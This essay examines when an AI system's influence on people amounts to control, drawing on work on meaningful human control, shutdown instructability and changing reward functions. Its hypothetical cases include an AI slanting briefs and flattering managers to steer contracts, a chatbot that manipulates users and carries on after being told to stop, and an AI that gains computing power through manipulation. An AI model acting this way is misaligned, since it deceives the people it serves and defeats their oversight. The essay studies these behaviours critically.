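Comparing how each party's wants affect the outcome fits an old definition of control. In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. A manager's normal states include signing and refusing, and the AI can get 70 of every 100 managers to do whichever it aims for.

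Dennett's definition distinguishes the AI from an honest engineer. The engineer may want the signature, but he would write the same report if he didn't, because he reports what the inspection found. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on his aim, even though his report changes as many decisions as the slanted brief does.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who defines freedom as not being under another's power, calls the objectionable kind of influence "alien control". He exempts people who offer sincere reasons that the listener can take or leave, because they leave the choice to the listener. This exemption covers the engineer but not the slanted brief. It is less clear whether it covers the AI that chose an easy trial of suppliers, since the trial's result was true and the manager was free to ignore it. The test of aims is stricter here. The outcome follows the AI's aim if the AI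 would have chosen the strict trial had it wanted the manager to refuse, even though the evidence was true.

### Tracking a person's reasons

Research on autonomous weapons produced a similar idea under the name "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in 2018 by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain their two necessary conditions:

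- **Tracking.** The whole system of people and machines responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it may have.

They compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the room's temperature, not its humidity. Dependence on values corresponds roughly to how far the mercury moves. Under the plain brief, the installation depends moderately on what the manager wants, while under the slanted one it depends mostly on the AI's aim.

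A person can choose a system's setting without the result reflecting her reasons for choosing it. In one scenario, an employer uses an AI to score job applicants' video interviews and sets the passing score herself. She hopes for a more diverse workforce, but the AI learned what a good applicant looks like from her current employees. The shortlist depends on the score she sets, but it may still reproduce the workforce she wanted to change.

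Tracking differs from dependence on values in that it concerns moral reasons rather than whatever a person happens to want. If the manager favoured the supplier because it was bribing her, an installation that followed her wishes exactly would still fail to track the relevant reasons. The tracing condition does little to protect the manager, because it requires only one person with the right understanding, and that could be a developer who knows that the assistant slants its briefs.

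### Setting goals and achieving them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues define control as being able to set realistic goals and achieve them reliably. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, which is why humanity doesn't control the sunrise. Most of the success that the manager who favours the supplier has after the slanted brief would probably have come about anyway too. She gets the equipment 95.5 per cent of the time after that brief, but she would have got it 86.5 per cent of the time without wanting it. The slant seems to serve her well because she gets the equipment only 32 per cent of the time after the plain brief.

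Chin and colleagues' account also helps to decide which of a person's goals to test. People have higher goals, such as keeping a site running cheaply, and lower goals meant to serve them, such as signing with a particular supplier. Chin and colleagues discuss people whom online recommendations have radicalised. These people may still want a fair and peaceful society, but they now pursue it in ways that don't bring it about. On this account, they have lost control even if they achieve every lower goal they set. A manager who wants low running costs but signs an expensive contract because of a slanted brief has likewise achieved the lower goal at the expense of the higher one. The test should therefore vary her higher goals, since the brief may have produced the lower ones.

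### A chatbot that follows the user's values and ignores her instructions

An outcome can follow what a person wants without her being in control. Carey and Everitt (2023) give an example in *Human Control*. A company has trained a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation, and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can influence whether a user asks it to shut down, and it can obey her or carry on, for instance by opening a new window.

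One possible policy is to leave her alone and do as she asks. Another is to manipulate her and then do the opposite of what she asks. Suppose the manipulation makes every user ask for the reverse of what is good for her:

| What is good for the user | What she asks for after the manipulation | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Stop | Continues |
| Stopping | Continue | Stops |

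The conversation ends exactly when the user's values require it, so the outcome depends completely on her values. It also depends completely on her instruction, but it is the opposite of what she instructs. An auditor who checked only whether changing either one changes the outcome would find full dependence on both.

Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the user. The manipulating chatbot meets this standard. They therefore define a stricter one, "shutdown instructability", with three conditions. H=0 means that the user asks for shutdown, S=0 that the system has shut down, and U is how good the result is for her, with 0 as a neutral level:

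- **Obedience.** The system always shuts down if asked: P(S=0 under do(H=0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance.** The user asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse for her than stopping. She may also ask more often than that.
- **Caution.** Shutting down would leave her no worse off than the neutral level on average: E(U under do(S=0)) ≥ 0.

A system that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the user. Whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral. Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant user would have no reason to turn it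 off.

The manipulating chatbot fails on obedience, because it carries on if told to stop. This matters even though every user gets what is good for her, because that result depends on the chatbot having worked out her values correctly, and she can't correct it if it is wrong. The same danger arises with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI has to learn a person's hidden preferences and serve them. Carey and Everitt report that such a system may ignore instructions if it starts from mistaken assumptions about what people want.

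Carey and Everitt also consider what would happen if the user's values changed, a test that the AI researcher Alex Turner proposed and called "non-obstruction". Suppose she comes to care only about the chatbot doing as she says. The manipulating chatbot still does the opposite, which gives her a value of −1, whereas shutting down would have given her 0. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes this test for every change of values and behaviour that leaves the user vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An outcome that depends on a person's values can therefore be evidence of her control, but only if the range of values considered includes wanting to decide for herself.

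### Manipulation that pays for itself

Even a system that meets all three conditions can manipulate people. Carey and Everitt admit that it could influence a user's mood, her preferences or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good at the same time. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user weighs the cure and the manipulation together against shutdown, and keeps the AI running.

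An assistant could do the same at the manager's company. Suppose it saves the company 10 a year on shipping, while its slanted briefs cost 3 a year in bad contracts. Keeping it on is worth 7 and switching it off is worth 0, so a vigilant manager leaves it on. She would prefer the savings without the slant, worth 10, but she can only keep the assistant as it is or switch it off.

Giving the briefs their own switch would help, because they would then be worth −3 and she would turn them off. The assistant could defeat this by putting the slant and the useful information in the same brief. The company would then have to compare each brief with a plain version of it, so it would again need a reference message.

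This gap follows from Carey and Everitt's choice to define their conditions by what the system does, so that researchers can test for them without knowing its intentions. An earlier, influential list of requirements for correctable AI, by Soares and others in 2015, instead says that a system must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt also acknowledge that their definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the user's true values. Anyone who could write those values down could build an AI to serve them, so for now the definitions are more useful for describing what an AI should achieve than for showing how to build one.

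### When the AI changes the values

The chatbot manipulated its users' requests but did not change their values. An AI that changes its users' values is the hardest case for this kind of test.

Suppose that a year of flattery leads every manager to favour the supplier, when only half did before, and that the assistant then sends plain briefs. The chance of installation doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. The outcome's dependence on the manager's values after a plain brief is still 0.32, because we calculate it by setting V from outside, which removes any arrow from the AI to V and so misses the effect of the flattery. The dependence test had the same fault one step later in the causal chain. Testing the values that produced these values would only move the fault one step earlier.

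Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can change people's moral judgements even after the conversation ends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and others with a neutral chatbot. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only 26 participants gave in the relevant cases, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Average ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed at first.

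The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice, so the chatbot may not have caused the change. The neutral condition can't rule this out by itself, because its ratings averaged close to the middle from the start, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the influence. This is weak evidence, since people can like an adviser whose purpose they have recognised. Participants who changed their verdicts on a few cases also didn't necessarily change their values. Even so, if the changes are real, asking people what they think a fortnight later wouldn't reveal their original views.

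### Choosing a baseline

If an AI can change what a person wants, we have to decide which of her wants the outcome should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight answers, treating each as an objective for an AI. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this at first, giving it a value of −100, but once converted he gives each further dose of conspiracy content a value of 100. An AI that serves whatever Bob wants at each moment therefore does better by converting him if it expects at least three rounds. An AI that serves what he wants at the end has even more reason to convert him, because his first objection no longer counts.

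Present values are therefore a poor baseline when the AI has had a hand in them. Three alternatives are the values a person had before contact with the AI, the values she would endorse on reflection, and the values she would now have if a neutral adviser had taken the AI's place. They give different verdicts on a manager who used to compare repair costs and has now signed for a modern machine that is expensive to repair:

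| Values that the contract should follow | If a year of flattery changed her standards | If accidents with older machines changed them |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | Follows them | Follows them |
| Her values before contact | Doesn't follow them | Doesn't follow them |
| Her values on reflection | Depends on what she learns while reflecting | Probably follows them |
| Her values under a neutral adviser | Doesn't follow them | Follows them, if the adviser would have reported the accidents |

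#### Values before contact

The first alternative is attractive because the AI can't have influenced what a person wanted before she started using it. But this alternative treats every later change as a loss, including what she learned from the accidents. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves its client's initial preferences, so it keeps encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought he came with, even if he would have questioned them in time. Similarly, an AI with this objective will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when he first uses the AI.

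The objective also does not stop an AI from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, even at the cost of his happiness. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him to pursue it. He becomes a poet and finds he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because being a poet is what he used to want.

#### Values on reflection

A person can learn from an AI's view by reflecting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, uses criteria based on such reflection to separate distorted value judgements from genuine moral learning. Under these criteria, a person has learned if she thinks about the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values, even if her position has changed.

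The criteria work for someone who adopts a view without thinking about it, but less well for the manager who is proud of her new standards, because the flattery also produced her pride. Stricter criteria would require her to still prefer modern machines after learning how the assistant had flattered her and seeing the repair costs. If she did, there would be more reason to call the preference hers. However, somebody has to decide what she should learn and how long she should think, and an AI that made those decisions would gain a new way to influence her. Carroll and colleagues classify idealised values of this sort as a "privileged" objective, and their main criticism is that choosing one is already a moral judgement.

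#### Values under a neutral adviser

The third alternative compares the manager with how she would be after a year of plain briefs. It excludes changes that plain briefs would also have caused, such as what she would have learned from them, and counts only the difference the flattery made. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar proposal, in which the AI serves the values people would have developed if it had done nothing. They object that such an AI would not help people improve on what they would have become by themselves, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Using a neutral adviser as the baseline, instead of an inactive AI, avoids part of this problem because a neutral adviser can still teach people.

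But it may be impossible to find one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people largely construct their preferences through interaction, so there is no finished set of preferences for an adviser to leave undisturbed. Even the way a question is asked can change the answer, since people may rank the same options differently when they choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. If this is right, a year of plain briefs would also shape the manager's standards, for instance by teaching her to care about whatever appears on the first page.

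This is a good objection to calling any adviser absolutely neutral. It matters less for a complaint about flattery, which only requires a comparison with an adviser that doesn't flatter. The company could randomly give some managers a year of plain briefs and others a year of flattering ones. The difference in what the two groups want at the end would show how far the flattery had moved them on average.

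### Proposals that use more than one set of values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites another approach, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding for herself, but it is riskier as an instruction to an AI that can influence her future values. Suppose the expensive contract is worth −4 to the manager's past self and 3 to her present self. It will be worth 3 to her future self if the flattery continues and −4 if it stops. With equal weights, the total is 2 in the first case and −5 in the second, so the assistant can justify the contract by continuing to flatter her.

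Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this. The AI may influence a person only if, under every set of values she could come to hold, she would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. An assistant could then recommend a machine that is both modern and cheap to repair, because the manager would approve with either set of standards. If the machine is modern but expensive to repair, the assistant has to stay silent. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule often allows only inaction, as it does with Bob. A silent adviser also withholds honest warnings along with flattery, a drawback that the rule can hide.

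Kanwal and Tran propose asking how an AI may influence the development of people's values, rather than which values it should satisfy. They want values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and open to the person's own endorsement on reflection, and that leave her better able to handle uncertainty. They also distinguish between short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. If the manager's taste in machines has changed but her concern for costs and safety hasn't, we can therefore ask whether the new taste serves the older concern. The proposal still needs a baseline, though, because manipulation and endorsement on reflection must both be defined before anyone can apply it. A developer that guided millions of people's values along approved paths would also have considerable control over them.

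People can have wishes about the process too. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. Her two requests conflict, so her values alone don't settle what the assistant should do. How she came to change her mind also matters. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health because this made her easier to satisfy, ordering the food would complete its own plan. If she would have changed her mind without this soothing, the assistant has much less reason to hold her to the rule.
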